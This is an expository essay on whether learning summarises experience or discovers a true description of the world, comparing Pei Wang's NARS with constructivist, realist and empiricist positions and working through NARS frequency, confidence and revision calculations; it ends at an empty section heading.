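# Does learning summarise experience or discover a true description of the world?

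## What is claimed, and what does it deny?

Learning is a lasting change in what a person, animal or machine expects and does, caused by what has happened to it. Theories of learning disagree about what that change amounts to. On one account, a learner gradually finds out what some part of the world is like, and it learns well to the extent that it gets this right. On the other, a learner only reorganises its past experience into a form that helps it predict and act, and there is nothing further for it to get right. Philosophers have debated the question mostly in relation to science. Designers of learning machines also face it, because they have to decide what the learning is for and when it is finished.

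Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has worked out the rival account in the fullest technical detail. His program NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, learns by drawing inferences from its experience so far. Wang described it in his 1995 doctoral dissertation and is still publishing on it. His web page *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a second edition of his book on the program's logic for 2025, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists a new monograph in Chinese for 2026.

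A commuter moves to a town where the bus stop has no timetable. Every weekday she writes down when the bus comes. After two months she expects it at about 8:12, a little later in rain, and she hardly ever misses it. Everyone agrees that she has learned something, but they disagree about whether it is a summary of her experience or a true description of how the bus runs.

Her experience is the stream of inputs she receives and actions she takes: the arrivals she saw, the times she set out, the days she ran. Wang (1998), in *Grounding the Meaning of Symbols on the System's Experience*, used "experience" only for the inputs, while his later online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, uses it for the whole history of interaction. Either way, it is all she has to learn from, and she has never been inside the bus depot.

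*A General Theory of Intelligence* defines learning as a process in which a system reorganises its experience to serve its goals better in a changing environment. According to the chapter on beliefs, the ultimate aim is an efficient connection, based on the past, between the system's goals and its actions, rather than a "true description" of the world. The commuter's goal is to be at work by nine, and her action is leaving the house. Her estimate of "about 8:12" is worth keeping because it connects the two. Wang would deny that the commuter has been building a model of the bus service.

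Wang asks that such beliefs be correct, compact and concrete, and admits that these demands conflict. The notebook with every arrival in it is the most correct record, but it is useless at a glance. "The bus comes in the morning" is compact but too vague for her to know when to leave. "The bus comes at 8:12" is concrete, but most mornings the bus is a minute or two off. Correctness here means agreement with the notebook, and none of the three demands refers to the bus company.

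On the realist account, learners estimate facts that hold independently of them. A bus leaves its depot whether or not anyone is waiting, and the commuter's expectation is a rough estimate of when it leaves and which route it takes. Philosophers have developed this position in most detail for science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides it into claims about the world (it exists independently of minds), meaning (statements about the world are literally true or false, even when they concern things nobody can observe) and knowledge (our best theories are true, or approximately true, of the world). Applied to the commuter, this means that "the driver sets out at 7:50" is true or false although she never sees him do it, and that two months of mornings may have taught her something about it. An ideal learner would end with a description of the service that is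 true whoever holds it and needs no later revision. Realists about science reserve their confidence for mature, well-tested theories, so extending it to commuters and machines is a further step.

Wang's denial is narrower than it sounds. He accepts that NARS has an environment. He also lets "internal thinking" simulate "external doing", so the system can reason about an action's effect without performing it, much as the commuter can work out in bed that leaving at 8:15 would make her late. Many researchers would call any internal structure that permits this a world model, and in that sense NARS can have one. Wang rejects grading that structure as true or false; he holds that a concept can only be good or bad.

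### Three claims that come apart

Wang usually makes three claims together. The product claim is that learning produces a summary of experience, a compact record that the learner uses to form expectations, and not a description of the world beyond that experience. The endpoint claim is that learning is open-ended, so any result may later be revised. The procedure claim is that learning does not follow an algorithm, meaning a finite set of exact instructions that fixes every step from input to output.

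He derives all of these claims from one assumption, that a learner has finite capacity, must act in time and may encounter anything. He calls this insufficient knowledge and resources. He argues that a system that has to stay open to unpredictable experience cannot follow a predetermined learning procedure or stop at a predetermined state. But one of these claims can be true and another false even if they share a premise, and many people have accepted one and rejected another.

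The product claim alone is compatible with there being one best result that a mechanical method will find. Instrumentalists about science, who treat talk of unobservable things as a device for predicting or systematising observations, can consistently accept such a result. Suppose the commuter's algorithm is to average all the arrivals in her notebook, and the bus service is stationary, meaning that its statistical regularities stay the same over time even though single mornings vary. Her average will then converge, which means that it will move less and less and settle in the long run on one value. She could throw the notebook away after a year and declare the matter closed, while still insisting that 8:12 was only ever a summary of the notebook. Wang discusses a related idea, that intelligence is the ability to compress information, and objects that even a perfect compression of the past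 gives no guidance in a situation the past does not contain.

Some well-known realists defend the endpoint claim. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that "the game of science is, in principle, without end," and that whoever declares a statement finally verified retires from the game (Popper 1959, in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*). He was still a realist, and one volume of his *Postscript* is titled *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996). These positions are consistent because one can aim at truth without ever reaching it. Realists generally concede that any of our best theories could turn out to be badly mistaken, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

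Popper's version of the endpoint claim is weak, however. It only forbids a learner to certify that it has finished, so a learner whose opinions stopped changing years ago could still obey it. A stronger version comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from reward. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) sets out to define problems in which the best agents never stop learning. It models the environment as a function that takes the history of everything that has happened so far, along with the agent's latest action, and returns probabilities for the next observation. The agent is also a function, which takes the history and returns probabilities for its next action. Learning means switching among a set of simpler behaviours as the history grows. An agent can stop learning if there is some possible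 history after which it follows just one of these behaviours for ever.

These authors don't need either of Wang's other claims. One of their examples of a switching rule is gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. Their first definitions also include an environment that exists before any agent has summarised anything.

Einstein, as quoted by Popper, makes the procedure claim without the product claim. He said that physicists search for universal laws from which one can deduce "a picture of the world", which is a realist's aim, but that "there is no logical path" to those laws, only intuition. Popper agreed that there is no logical method of having new ideas, but he applied this only to inventing hypotheses and thought that testing them proceeds by deduction. Wang (2021) goes further in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, writing that NARS has no overall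 learning algorithm for inventing, testing or anything else, although each of its small steps follows an algorithm.

### When the route changes

Suppose the commuter has kept her notebook, and after a year it holds 200 mornings with an average arrival of 8:12. Then the company reroutes the bus past a new hospital, and it starts to arrive at 8:30. After five such mornings, the average of all 205 entries is only 8:12 and 26 seconds, while the average of the last five is 8:30. Using every morning was the better method while the service was unchanged, because it smoothed out day-to-day variation in traffic, but now it is much worse than using only the last five.

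This is roughly what Wang expects of any learner. In stable surroundings, a system forms stable beliefs that handle routine problems efficiently, but their stability is a bias when something new turns up. The system first tries the "good old ways" and thinks differently only when they fail. The more evidence it has accumulated, the less a given amount of new evidence changes its beliefs.

Wang would say that the commuter's expectation failed on the first morning of the new route, but that she was rational to hold it. He defines success as choosing the behaviour with the best expectation of achieving current goals, given available knowledge and resources. He rejects correct or optimal behaviour as the standard because it would compare what a learner does with experience it has not yet had and ignore the limits under which it acted. He judges a conclusion against past experience, not against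 future experience or objective reality.

A realist can accept all of that as an account of reasonable belief and still want to judge whether the belief is true. On the morning of the change, the commuter's belief about the service became false before she had left the house or had any evidence against it. A realist can say that her belief was well-founded but wrong, while under Wang's standard we can't call it wrong. This is the clearest practical difference between the accounts. It matters little to the commuter, who will revise her belief either way, but it matters more to anyone who compares two learners with different pasts and wants to know which of them is right about the bus.

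Whether the change shows that learning has no endpoint depends on the learner's hypothesis class, the set of descriptions it can consider. If the commuter can consider only descriptions of the form "a fixed time, give or take some minutes", she must start again with every new route. If she can also consider "the company redraws its routes each September", the change is another regularity to learn, and a realist can say that the correct description was always of this larger pattern. Wang would presumably reply that nobody is entitled to assume that this pattern exists. NARS is designed without assumptions about the content of its experience, and the company might next be sold, or abolish the route. Reinforcement learning researchers study such problems under the name "continual" or "non-stationary", and *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) sorts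 them by the scope of the change and by what drives it. This sorting is sensible because "the world changes" is too vague a premise to support a conclusion about whether learning can end.

### What would count for or against each claim

The arguments for and against the product claim are mostly philosophical. Constructivists such as Ernst von Glasersfeld support it, holding that a learner builds its knowledge from experience and can never compare it with the world directly. The miracle argument opposes it, holding that our best theories predict so accurately that their success would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. The commuter's record at catching the bus gives that argument little support, because one morning resembles the next and the notebook explains her success well enough. It would be harder to maintain that her notes only summarise her mornings if she used them to work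 out where the bus must come from, and then correctly predicted when it passes a stop she had never stood at. Even then, critics could reply, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen did, that theories are like organisms in that only the successful ones survive, so their success needs no explanation. Experiments can also provide evidence. If learners with different experience reliably ended up with the same internal structure, it would be hard to attribute that structure to any one learner's past.

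Theorems relevant to the endpoint claim state conditions under which a learner is sure to converge, so the dispute moves to whether a given learner meets them. Some models have an endpoint built in. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the field usually represents the environment as a Markov decision process, a model in which the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Every such process has at least one optimal fixed policy, so an endpoint exists before any learning starts. The paper proposes treating learning as adaptation instead, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) develops this proposal with ideas from evolution.

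Whether an agent has stopped learning depends on which set of simpler behaviours we describe it as searching through. Suppose that after a muddled first week the commuter always sets out according to the average of her last five arrivals. If the set contains only fixed departure times, she keeps switching between them, and so keeps learning, for as long as the arrivals vary. If it also contains the rule "go by the last five", she stopped learning after a week. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent can be described as searching through infinitely many such sets, so watching the commuter cannot settle whether she has stopped learning.

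The procedure claim depends still more on a definition. Wang explains that an effective procedure in mathematics consists of finitely many exact instructions, is deterministic and always terminates. If termination is part of what "algorithm" means, a learner that never stops follows no algorithm, and the procedure claim adds very little to the endpoint claim. Without that requirement, the commuter follows an algorithm even if she never stops updating her running average. Wang and Li (2016) give a different reason in *Different Conceptions of Learning*. They argue that many small algorithms interacting do not amount to one overall algorithm for a task, and that the relation between input and output never settles into a fixed mapping. If the commuter is asked in March and again in October when the bus comes, her answers will differ, so no fixed rule leads from the question alone to her answer,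 though one could still lead there from the question and her whole notebook. Wang describes the design of NARS as a function from the system's experience to the state of its memory, and NARS runs on an ordinary computer. The argument therefore has to be about the level at which one looks for the algorithm, which running the program will not settle.

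## Can knowledge be checked against the world itself?

Constructivists defend the product claim by arguing that we can check a belief only against more experience. Suppose the commuter wants to know whether her belief about the bus is true, as well as whether it has got her to work. She can wait at the stop another morning, ask the driver, or read the duty roster at the depot. Each check gives her something more to see or hear, but none lets her compare her belief with the bus service as it is when nobody is experiencing it.

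Von Glasersfeld (1984), in *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism*, takes the argument that we can't check knowledge against the world itself from the ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who used the example of an apple that seems smooth, scented, sweet and yellow. To find out whether it really is, we would have to compare our perceptions with the apple as it was before we perceived it, but we can only perceive it again. Von Glasersfeld thinks Kant made the problem worse by arguing that space and time belong to our way of experiencing. If Kant was right, we can't even be sure that there is one separate object in front of us for our perceptions to be right or wrong about.

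If the bus doesn't come at 8:12, the commuter knows that something she believed was wrong. If it does come, she learns only that her belief passed this test, which many other beliefs would also have passed. Perhaps she thinks the driver leaves the depot at 7:50 and comes straight down the main road. An arrival at 8:12 fits that belief, but it fits equally well with a driver who leaves at 7:40 and stops for coffee. She could follow the bus to find out about the coffee, but her new belief would also be only one of many that fit what she had seen. Constructivists conclude that a learner can discover that a belief fails, but never that it matches reality.

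### A spoon that doesn't rattle

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, gave constructivists their account of how anyone learns under these conditions. Von Glasersfeld (1989), in *Cognition, Construction of Knowledge, and Teaching*, explains it with an infant who has a rattle. The infant discovers that shaking the rattle makes a pleasing noise, and forms what Piaget called a scheme, which has three parts: the infant recognises a kind of situation (something graspable with a rounded end), acts (picks it up and shakes it), and expects a result (the noise).

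When the infant finds a spoon in a high chair, he or she will probably shake that too. For von Glasersfeld, the spoon is a rattle from the infant's point of view, because the infant perceives only the features that fit the scheme, although an adult would say the infant has mistaken one for the other. Piaget called this assimilation, which means treating a new experience as a case of a familiar one by ignoring whatever is different about it. If a scheme requires features *a*, *b* and *c*, an object with *a*, *b*, *c* and *x* will fit if the learner ignores *x*.

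But the spoon makes no noise when shaken. The disappointment may lead the infant to look more closely at the spoon, notice some feature *x* that spoons have and rattles lack, and stop expecting spoons to rattle. Piaget called such a change in the scheme accommodation. A pleasant surprise can also set off learning. If the spoon hits the table with a bang that the infant enjoys, the infant may acquire a new scheme for banging spoons.

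In this account, the infant does not need to find out what spoons are like in themselves, though it cannot choose whether the spoon rattles. Von Glasersfeld grants that his theory must presuppose at least a tendency to look for repetition, a memory, the ability to judge experiences alike or different, and a preference for some experiences over others.

### Keys and locks

Von Glasersfeld accepts that the world contains obstacles we didn't put there, but he disagrees with realists about how successful knowledge relates to them. Realists want knowledge to match reality, as new paint matches the colour already on a wall, whereas he wants it to fit, as a key fits a lock. A burglar's key can look quite unlike ours and still open our door, so a key can work without being a copy of anything. He replaces truth with this kind of fit, which he calls viability. A belief is viable if it stands up to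 experience and lets its holder predict, bring about or avoid what matters to her.

Von Glasersfeld compares the way experience tests beliefs with natural selection. An environment kills the organisms that cannot live in it and leaves the rest alone. None of the survivors is the "fittest" unless an observer adds a further standard, such as economy or elegance. In the same way, experience removes beliefs that fail but doesn't rank those that remain. Von Glasersfeld admits that he is stretching the comparison a little, since philosophers rarely die of their inadequate ideas. He still concludes that a successful belief is one way to reach a goal, and that its success doesn't show how many other ways there are. Someone who holds this view has no reason to expect two good learners to end up with the same beliefs.

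He also thinks that failure teaches us less about the world than it seems to. We encounter the world only where our constructions break down, he says, and we have to describe the breakdown in the same concepts that failed. A bricklayer who builds only with bricks has to put an arch over every door and window. The bricklayer would be wrong to conclude that this is a law of the world, because the need for arches comes from building only with bricks.

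The bricklayer example is a good warning, but the lock and key example supports von Glasersfeld less well than he supposes. A key that opens a lock carries some information about it, because the key would not have opened many other locks. Locksmiths can cut a key for a lock they cannot see into by turning a blank in it, filing the blank where the pins leave marks, and trying again. Von Glasersfeld could answer that the locksmith's idea of the pins is also a construction, made from a locksmith's concepts. That is true, but the construction can still be correct about where the pins are.

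### Indirect access, or no match at all?

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a modest thesis with a radical one. The modest thesis is that learners have only indirect access to the world, because everything they know about it comes through interaction. The radical thesis is that talk of knowledge matching the world is useless and we should give it up.

The IDEAL Course is an online course on building machines that learn by interacting. Its *Introduction to constructivist epistemology (theory of knowledge)* credits philosophers since Kant with the view that we know the world only as it appears to us through sensing and acting. But it adds that if you stretch out your arm repeatedly and always feel the same thing, you may infer that something constant in the world makes this possible. In *Knowing without Metaphysics*, von Glasersfeld (1991) calls constructivism that stops at this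 point "trivial", because its proponents haven't given up the idea that knowledge can or should represent an independent world.

The argument about checking supports the modest thesis well. It supports the radical thesis only if we add the premise that we have no use for a comparison we can never carry out. Von Glasersfeld gives an example that counts against this premise. He describes researchers who want to know how a particular child does sums. They cannot observe the child's thinking directly, so they build a model of it, which they can never compare with the thinking itself. They can only hope that the model fits what they have observed and will continue to fit.

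Suppose a child adds eight and five and gets thirteen. She may have counted on from eight, or she may have split the five into two and three to make a ten first. If a researcher's model assumes that she counted, it can fit all her right answers and still be wrong about how she reached them. Because the model might not match her method, the researcher has a reason to set another sum even when nothing has gone wrong so far. Von Glasersfeld would say that the child, too, is something the researcher has constructed from experience, but few researchers would think this makes the question of how she got to thirteen any less real.

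The argument also targets certainty, which most realists gave up long ago. Von Glasersfeld remarks that bringing in probability would mean giving up the condition that knowledge must be certain, and a realist can happily do so. If the commuter follows the bus three times and sees no coffee stop, the coffee theory becomes less probable, and she has evidence about the service without stepping outside her experience. The odds between two descriptions after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the descriptions gave to that observation. If two descriptions give the same probability to every possible experience, that ratio is always one and the odds never change. Constructivists are right that experience can't decide between such descriptions, but the commuter's theories give different probabilities to what she might see, as do most of the rivals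 that learners have to choose between.

Alexander Riegler, a constructivist philosopher in Brussels, argues for the radical thesis in another way. His *Knowledge and Belief* cites a well-known formal model of how a system should revise its beliefs when it receives new information. Peter Gärdenfors, one of the model's inventors, wrote that truth and falsity are irrelevant to analysing belief systems, since the model deals only with how beliefs fit together. That is a fair description of the model, but we can still ask whether the beliefs are true, just as we can check a consistent ledger against the money in the bank.

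### Self-refutation and solipsism

Riegler also repeats the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's argument that a nerve cell's response encodes how strongly something has affected it, not what that thing was. On this view, the brain receives only uniform electrical impulses and has to make a world from them. Yet this argument relies on facts about nerves, and a radical constructivist holds that nobody knows how nerves are in themselves. According to 3:16 AM's *(Radical) Constructivism*, an essay in an online philosophy magazine, this is the realist's main objection, that the constructivist cannot do without realist presuppositions. In its bluntest form, the objection is that "knowledge never matches reality" is an exception to itself if it is a true account of what knowledge is really like, and that otherwise it is hard to see why anyone should accept it.

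Von Glasersfeld replies that he never offered constructivism as a true account, since doing so would contradict one of his own principles. He offers it as a way of thinking, which people should judge mainly by its usefulness. He also thinks it cannot be proved. In 1711 an anonymous reviewer complained that the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico, whom von Glasersfeld regards as the first true constructivist, had given a sample of his metaphysics rather than a proof of it. Von Glasersfeld thinks the reviewer misunderstood, because Vico could not give a kind of proof that he claimed was impossible. Findings about nerves, he says, can corroborate constructivism without proving it.

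This makes the position consistent, but it also means that someone who finds it more useful to think in terms of truth has no reason to stop. Von Glasersfeld's main evidence that the position is useful comes from schools, where constructivist teachers ask why a wrong answer made sense to the pupil who gave it. That is probably good teaching, but a teacher who believes that sums have right answers can do it just as well.

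The second charge is solipsism, the belief that nothing exists apart from one's own mind. If I build my world out of my own experience, then other people seem to be part of what I have built. Von Glasersfeld answers that constructivism is about what we can know, not what exists. He has never denied that there is a world beyond experience, only that we can know it. He thinks realists are the ones who have to retreat into their own minds if they take the sceptics' arguments seriously, because they demand that knowledge match reality.

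Von Glasersfeld also gives other people a special part in his theory. In his example, you have arranged to meet a friend after a snowfall. You know from your own driving that the longer of two roads is quicker in snow, so you predict that your friend will take it. He does, and he gives the reason you had in mind. What you know about snow now seems much more like a fact independent of you both. Von Glasersfeld holds that this kind of corroboration produces the only objectivity there can be.

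The reply clears him of solipsism as a doctrine, since he denies nothing about what exists. The story about the friend works less well. The friend's agreement is impressive because he has his own eyes and his own experience of snow. If I may treat him only as my construct, then one of my schemes has agreed with another, and I have learned much less. For his agreement to count as full corroboration, I have to believe that he really exists apart from me, which the modest thesis allows but the radical one gives me no way to say.

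### What agreement and success might show

Like the constructivists, Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism, thought that inquiry begins in doubt, ends in settled belief, and never gets outside experience. But he kept the notion of truth. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) he defined the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and the real as what that opinion represents. His example was the speed of light. One investigator works from the aberration of starlight, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and a third with apparatus on the ground. Their results differ at first, but converge on one value as each improves his method, whatever any of them hoped to find.

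Von Glasersfeld calls constructivism a form of pragmatism, so the difference between him and Peirce is instructive. Both judge beliefs by what happens when people act on them. Von Glasersfeld expects many viable answers, while Peirce expects one, and thinks that the steady movement towards it is a sign of something that our thinking does not control. (Separately trained neural networks that came to resemble one another would be a mechanical case of the same thing.)

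Peirce's definition also has difficulties. Inquirers can't tell when they have reached the end of inquiry, and many facts leave no traces. Nobody will discover how often the bus driver yawned on a given morning in 1974, but he yawned some definite number of times. Peirce also conceded that human perversity might delay agreement indefinitely, or even make everyone accept an arbitrary opinion for as long as the species lasts, but he insisted that this would not change what a sufficiently long investigation would have concluded. That seems right, but it makes the definition depend on what people would agree on rather than what they do agree on. The obvious explanation of why they would agree on 299,792 kilometres per second as the speed of light is that light travels at that speed.

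The miracle argument starts from the success of science rather than from agreement. It is named after Hilary Putnam's 1975 remark that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Putnam had turned against the stronger doctrine of metaphysical realism by the time he wrote *Reason, Truth and History*, the book in which von Glasersfeld found his definition of it. The most persuasive cases are predictions of something quite unlike the evidence used to build the theory. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a competition of the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Poisson, a judge who opposed the wave theory, worked out that it predicted a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc, which seemed absurd. François Arago set up the experiment and found the spot, which had played no part in building the theory.

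The spot is what one would expect if light really does behave like a wave, but it is hard to see how the wave theory predicted it if the theory only summarised earlier observations. Van Fraassen's reply is that only successful theories survive, which resembles von Glasersfeld's account of viability. This explains why the theories in our textbooks are successful, but Peter Lipton pointed out in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991) that it doesn't explain why any particular theory succeeds. Similarly, if a club admits only people with red hair, the rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why Arthur, one of the members, has it.

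A more awkward objection is that the argument assumes what it has to prove. It infers that a theory is probably true because its truth would best explain its success, and people who doubt realism doubt that inference when it leads to things nobody can observe. The American philosopher Larry Laudan made this objection in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), where he also listed past theories that were successful but are now thought to be false.

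### Right about light, wrong about the ether

Laudan's list contains theories that were successful in their day but described things we now think never existed. It includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, the phlogiston that chemists thought escaped from burning things, caloric (a fluid thought to cause heat), and the ether. Laudan believed he could extend the list almost without limit. If so many successful theories have turned out to be false, success is a poor sign of truth, and our own best theories will probably turn out to be false too. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

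Realists have removed some theories from the list. Humoral medicine, for instance, never predicted anything as unexpected as Poisson's spot. A list of failures also doesn't give a rate of failure unless we know how many successful theories have lasted. But realists can't remove the ether, because it is part of the case that makes the miracle argument attractive. Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in the ether, a medium filling all space, and physicists have since concluded that there is no such medium. So a theory can apparently make a near-miraculous prediction while being wrong about what it describes.

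John Worrall, in *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?* (1989), accepted this and asked what had survived. He pointed to Fresnel's equations for the light that a surface reflects. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, the size of the reflected wave relative to the incoming one is

sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*),

where *i* is the angle at which the light arrives and *r* the angle at which it continues inside the material, both measured from a line at right angles to the surface. If such light strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees, *r* is about 28 degrees and the ratio comes to about 0.30. Brightness goes with the square of the wave's size, so the glass reflects about 9 per cent of the light. A physicist today calculates the same 9 per cent from the same formula, which follows from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields. Fresnel was wrong about what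 vibrates and right about how the vibrations are related. Structural realism is the view that science gets hold of relations like these and carries them forward from one theory to the next, while its ideas about the nature of the things related may be mistaken.

This is probably the realists' best answer to Laudan's list, and it limits what they can claim. The commuter may be right about the order and spacing of the buses but quite wrong about why they run that way. The answer does not reconcile realism with constructivism, because von Glasersfeld explicitly includes shared structure, or "an equivalence of relations", in the matching he rejects.

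Worrall admitted that Fresnel's case was unusually tidy. Old equations more often survive only as approximations, as Newton's laws of motion do for things that move much more slowly than light. The mathematician Max Newman raised a more serious difficulty against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If all we know of the unobserved world is that the things in it stand in some relations with a certain structure, we know almost nothing, because relations with that structure can be defined on any collection with enough members. To say more, a structural realist has to say which relations are the real ones, and that requires knowing something besides structure.

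### Believing only what could be observed

Van Fraassen's own position is between the two camps. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he set out constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things and events are all true. He called it "constructive" because he saw scientific activity as "construction rather than discovery", meaning the construction of models that agree with what can be observed. He agrees with realists that a statement about electrons is literally true or false, but he thinks a scientist can accept a theory of electrons, work with it and use it to explain things while remaining agnostic about whether electrons exist.

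Van Fraassen's view is very different from von Glasersfeld's. Empirical adequacy covers everything observable, past and future, whether or not anyone is there to observe it, so believing that a theory is adequate goes far beyond any learner's experience. Buses, drivers and depots are observable, so van Fraassen would agree with a realist that the commuter is right or wrong about when the driver sets out. He disagrees with the realist only about what nobody could observe even in favourable circumstances.

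Critics have concentrated on where van Fraassen draws the line between observable and unobservable things. Grover Maxwell argued in 1962 that there is a smooth series from looking through a window to using spectacles, binoculars and a microscope, with no point at which observing stops. Van Fraassen answered that a vague distinction can still be real if it has clear cases on both sides. Jupiter's moons, which we see through a telescope, count as observable because an astronaut could go and look at them, but nobody could go and look at a particle that leaves a track in a cloud chamber. This is a reasonable answer about vagueness, but it does not explain why the limits of human eyesight should matter so much to what it is rational to believe.

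### Truth as predicted experience

A discussion on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning well, reached the same questions from a different direction. Many of its members think of beliefs as a map and of reality as the territory, so that a belief is true if the map agrees with the territory. Gordon Seidoh Worley (2022), in *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, objected that this makes us assume a territory before we have any way of judging what is true. He proposed that beliefs are true to the extent that they predict what we experience. We have to rely on experience in any case, he argued, and every further assumption is another chance to be mistaken. (Wang's definition of truth by evidence is a backward-looking relative of this proposal.)

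One commenter asked Worley whether he had left the old theory behind at all. The commenter reasoned that if a belief is true because it stands in the right relation to experience, then experience has replaced reality in the theory and prediction has replaced matching. Worley replied that on his account predictions can be checked only against more experience, so there is nothing independent for them to correspond with. Another commenter wanted to distinguish prediction from accuracy, and gave the example of a broken clock that always shows ten. Anyone who happens to look at it at ten makes a correct prediction, but for no good reason.

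The longest exchange was about whether a complete description of the world from no particular point of view makes sense. A commenter who thought it does gave the example of the Game of Life, a computer model in which every square of a grid is either on or off and fixed rules determine each square's next state from its neighbours. On an *N* by *N* grid, a list of *N*² ons and offs for each step describes everything that happens. A big enough grid could contain creatures who observe and reason. None of them could ever write out the list, but a creature who said "there is such a list, and it obeys these four rules" would be correct.

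The commenter then asked Worley whether he was claiming that the idea of such a description is nonsense, that we cannot be certain whether it makes sense, or that it makes sense but is out of our reach. Worley leaned towards calling it nonsense, because a creature inside the grid could only infer the list and never have it. The commenter replied that this was an argument for the description being out of reach. He added that the possibility of the creature being mistaken didn't help Worley's case, since one can be mistaken about anything, including whether seven is a prime number. Worley did not give the defence the commenter wanted of the claim that the idea is nonsense.

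He finally suggested that the creature treat the list as a hypothesis and become more confident in it each time one of its predictions comes true, until it is almost certain of something true. Worley agreed that this can be done, but he objected to assuming an objective world before inferring it from experience. His objection concerns the order in which a learner is entitled to believe things, and a realist can accept it.

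## How does a system learn by summarising its experience?

A learner that starts from experience alone needs to track how well experience has supported each of its beliefs. NARS gives every belief two numbers, one for the share of the evidence that supports it and one that grows with the amount of evidence. Everything the program learns about the world takes this form, and it updates the numbers using a small set of fixed rules.

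The design comes from the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, divides it into three conditions. The system is finite, so its capacity for processing information never grows. It works in real time, so every task has a time limit, and a new task may arrive while the system is busy with an old one. It is also open, which means people may tell it or ask it anything they can express in its formal language, Narsese, even if this contradicts what it already believes.

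NARS has to give the best answer it can find in the time allowed. Wang called the system "non-axiomatic" because new evidence can change any of its beliefs about the world, so none of them is an axiom. A program that proves theorems in geometry has a much easier task, because its axioms never change, a proof may take as many steps as it needs, and the program can answer "I don't know" when it finds no proof.

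### Counting ravens

The basic sentence in Narsese has the form "S → P", which means roughly "S is a kind of P". For example, "ravens are black" becomes "ravens are a kind of black thing". Wang calls this relation inheritance, and two properties define it completely. Everything is a kind of itself, and if ravens are a kind of bird and birds are a kind of animal, then ravens are a kind of animal.

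Each raven the system knows about is a piece of evidence for or against that sentence. A black raven is positive evidence and a raven of any other colour is negative. If *w*+ is the amount of positive evidence and *w* is the total amount, the two numbers are

*f* = *w*+ / *w*  and  *c* = *w* / (*w* + *k*).

Wang calls *f* the frequency and *c* the confidence. The constant *k*, which is 1 by default, stands for a fixed amount of evidence that might arrive in the near future. If the system knows of ten ravens and nine are black, the frequency is 9/10, or 0.90, and the confidence is 10/11, or about 0.91. Wang writes the pair after the belief as its truth value.

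Frequency alone doesn't show how easily new evidence could change a belief. *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Wang, 2001) compares a system that knows of one crow, a black one, with a system that knows of 10,000 crows, all black. The frequency is 1 in both cases, but the confidence is 0.5 in the first and 0.9999 in the second. A white crow would halve the first system's frequency and hardly affect the second's.

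Confidence therefore measures how far the next piece of evidence can move the frequency. If nine of ten observed ravens are black, an eleventh raven will change the frequency to either 9/11 or 10/11. These values differ by 1/11, which is one minus the confidence. No finite number of ravens can raise the confidence to 1, and Wang reserves that value for definitions and mathematics, which he treats as conventions.

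Evidence can also come from properties. Suppose a system knows that fish live in water, have fins and breathe through gills, and it has to judge whether whales are a kind of fish. Whales live in water and have fins, which are two pieces of positive evidence, but they lack gills, which is one piece of negative evidence. Wang adds this evidence to the evidence from particular whales. A frequency in NARS therefore often combines how many cases fit with how many properties match, so we can't always read it as a proportion of cases.

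The system also does not usually count cases this neatly. A user can type in "ravens are black (0.90, 0.91)", or the system can derive this from other beliefs. In either case, Wang takes the numbers to mean that the belief is as strong as it would be if the system had checked ten ravens under ideal conditions and found nine of them black.

### Five more ravens

Suppose another source now reports on five more ravens, only two of which are black. Its truth value for "ravens are black" is (0.40, 0.83). NARS merges the two judgements by a rule called revision, which simply adds up the evidence. With *k* = 1, the amount of evidence behind a judgement is *c* / (1 − *c*), so the system can recover the ten old ravens and the five new ones from the confidences. The new frequency is the average of the old ones, weighted by those amounts:

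*f* = (10 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.40) / 15 = 11/15, or about 0.73.

The new confidence is 15/16, or about 0.94. It rose even though the sources disagree badly, because it depends only on the amount of evidence. The result would be the same if the five ravens had come first.

The calculation is right only if the five ravens are new. If they were among the original ten, adding them would count them twice. NARS tries to detect when two judgements share evidence, but Wang thinks a system with limited resources can't trace how much each raven contributed to each judgement. So when the evidence overlaps, the system keeps the judgement with the higher confidence and ignores the other. Here it would keep (0.90, 0.91), which is correct if all five were among the ten. If only one of them was, the system loses the evidence from the four new ravens.

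To choose between beliefs, the system combines the two numbers into an expectation, *e* = *c*(*f* − ½) + ½. This moves the frequency towards one half, and moves it further when there is less evidence. If nine out of ten observed ravens are black, the expectation is 0.86. A single black crow gives only 0.75, although its frequency is higher, so if the system had to bet, it would rather bet that the next raven is black than that the next crow is.

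That preference depends on *k*. With *k* = 0.1, the raven's expectation is 0.90 and the crow's is 0.95, so the system would bet on the crow instead. Wang calls *k* a "personality parameter" and says it has no best value. Two copies of NARS with the same experience but different values of *k* may therefore reasonably act in opposite ways. But their disagreement about any one belief shrinks as evidence accumulates, because *k* matters less as *w* grows.

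### From ravens to birds

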